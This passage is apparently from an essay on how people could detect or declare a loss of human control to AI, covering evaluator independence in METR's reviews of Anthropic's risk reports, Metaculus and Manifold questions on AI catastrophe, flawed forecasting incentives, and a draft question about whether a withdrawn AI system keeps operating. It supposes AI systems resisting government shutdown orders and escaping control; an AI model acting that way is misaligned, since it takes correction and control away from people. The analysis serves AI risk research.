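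METR has sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence, which is evidence that it does not merely approve what the company writes. But it agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict in its reviews of both the February and August risk reports, so it has not yet had to announce a risk that the company denied. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but according to The Next Web, it had not done so when the August report appeared.

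Declaring that humanity had lost control to AI would strain evaluators' independence far more than declaring a climate tipping point crossed. The evaluators might use AI to gather evidence and depend on AI companies for access, and in a gradual loss of control they would be among the people losing influence. One partial safeguard, the author's own suggestion, is to require evaluators to confirm each year that people have passed certain tests of control. The public would treat a missing confirmation as a warning. This would help if someone prevented the evaluators from speaking, but not if someone had persuaded them that people were still in control.

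### Forecasts that may never pay

Forecasting websites already have questions about AI catastrophes. On Metaculus, where people earn scores for accurate forecasts, one question is *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), "when will the last human die?" In January 2025, the median answer of 66 forecasters was 2046. They had to assume extinction before 2300, so their answer doesn't show how likely they thought it was. The question closes in 2250 and settles in 2300, but if humanity is extinct by then, no human will be left to award or receive the scores.

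Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it happen?* (2019) settles in 2100. In December 2024, the median forecast from 161 forecasters was June 2036. Another proposed Metaculus question, *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, concerned whether such a system would cause at least a given number of deaths, from 100 to 1 million, before 2050. This question is easier to settle because officials can count deaths. But a faulty AI could kill 100 people without anyone losing control of their society, and a gradual loss of control might kill nobody.

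*Public opinion, late 2025*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold, was much easier to settle. It depended on an Ipsos poll about the threat of an AI defence system "breaking free of human control". In 2024, 60% of respondents had called the threat very or somewhat real, and people bet on whether the next figure would be higher. The poll produces a clear result, but it measures only what people fear.

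*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a "resolution council" that would use its own judgement to settle questions that have no obvious method of resolution. The paper also marks some questions as possibly unresolvable and suggests paying experienced forecasters to answer them anyway. A council settles who decides only if it survives the loss of control and can still speak freely.

Forecasters may also have no reason to give their true opinion. For example, a forecaster might believe a takeover has a 20% chance, but expect any reward to be worth only a tenth as much after one, because the website may not pay or she may not be alive to collect. In a market where a correct bet pays $1, she would pay at most 2 cents for a bet on yes (0.2 × 0.1). She would bet on no only if a bet on yes cost more than 20 cents, so any price from 2 to 20 cents would be compatible with her belief.

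Scores have the same flaw. A logarithmic scoring rule normally rewards honest forecasts, but here she would maximize her expected score by reporting 2.4% (0.02/(0.02 + 0.8)). Some people will answer honestly anyway, but a low forecast could come from either optimism or this incentive.

### A question that people could settle

A better question would settle soon and wouldn't require anyone to prove that a change was permanent. The author's own draft builds on the withdrawal test:

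> Suppose a national government orders that an AI system with at least 10 million users in its country be taken out of use, and the order takes effect between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. After 180 days, does the system still do more than 10% of its earlier work there, even though the government is still trying to enforce the order and the operators are trying to obey it? A panel of nine people, named before the order by institutions in three countries, will decide by 31 December 2030. The answer is yes if at least seven of them are at least 90% sure that it does, and no otherwise. If no such order takes effect, the question is void.

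Bets on this question would probably pay out even if the answer were yes, because one failed withdrawal would rarely stop a website from working. For the same reason, a yes would fall far short of showing that humanity had lost control.

It could also give the wrong answer. If criminals ran stolen copies, the panel would answer yes even though people controlled every copy. The panel would answer no if the AI obeyed a minor order but would have resisted a major one. It would also answer no if six members were sure and three were not, so a no might mean only that the evidence was unclear. If governments had become too dependent on AI to order any withdrawal, the question would be void in the situation it was meant to detect.

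A large panel protects against error less than it seems to if its members rely on the same source. If each of nine members had a 20% chance of being wrongly sure that the answer was yes, and their mistakes were independent, at least seven would be wrong in about one case in 3,200. If all nine relied on the same AI-written summary, and it misled them 20% of the time, the panel would be wrong in one case in five. The panel should therefore collect some of its evidence without AI, and its members should not all use the same source.

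### When to give a verdict

A panel could give a verdict for a fixed date, publish a probability and revise it every year, or wait and judge in retrospect.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is an example of an assessment tied to a stated period. It covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally during that time. Readers know which systems it concerns, and later evidence can prove it wrong. But it goes out of date quickly, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was.

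A yearly probability of a takeover makes the uncertainty explicit and can change gradually, without a dramatic declaration, but it is very hard to check. Suppose one panel puts the risk at 10% a year and another at 2%. The probability of five years without a takeover is 59% (0.9⁵) on the first panel's estimate and 90% (0.98⁵) on the second's, so five such years would favour the second estimate by only about 1.5 to 1.

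Retrospective judgments can draw on the most evidence. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of what the weapons risk had been in February from very low to low, after discovering that its filters for biological weapons had been off on some platforms for eleven months. METR (2026) also used hindsight when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on its evidence alone, but agreed in May, partly because nobody had publicly reported by then that the model could automate a key field of research.

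Hindsight can correct a verdict about one model, but it can't establish that control was permanently lost. People who are free to investigate and announce that they lost control ten years earlier have regained at least some of it, and if they never regain it, nobody may be free to give the verdict. A panel would instead have to publish the probability of permanent loss in advance. The harm from each kind of error would determine how high that probability must be before governments act. The dated verdicts could then concern smaller matters that people can observe, such as whether a ministry managed without AI for a month.
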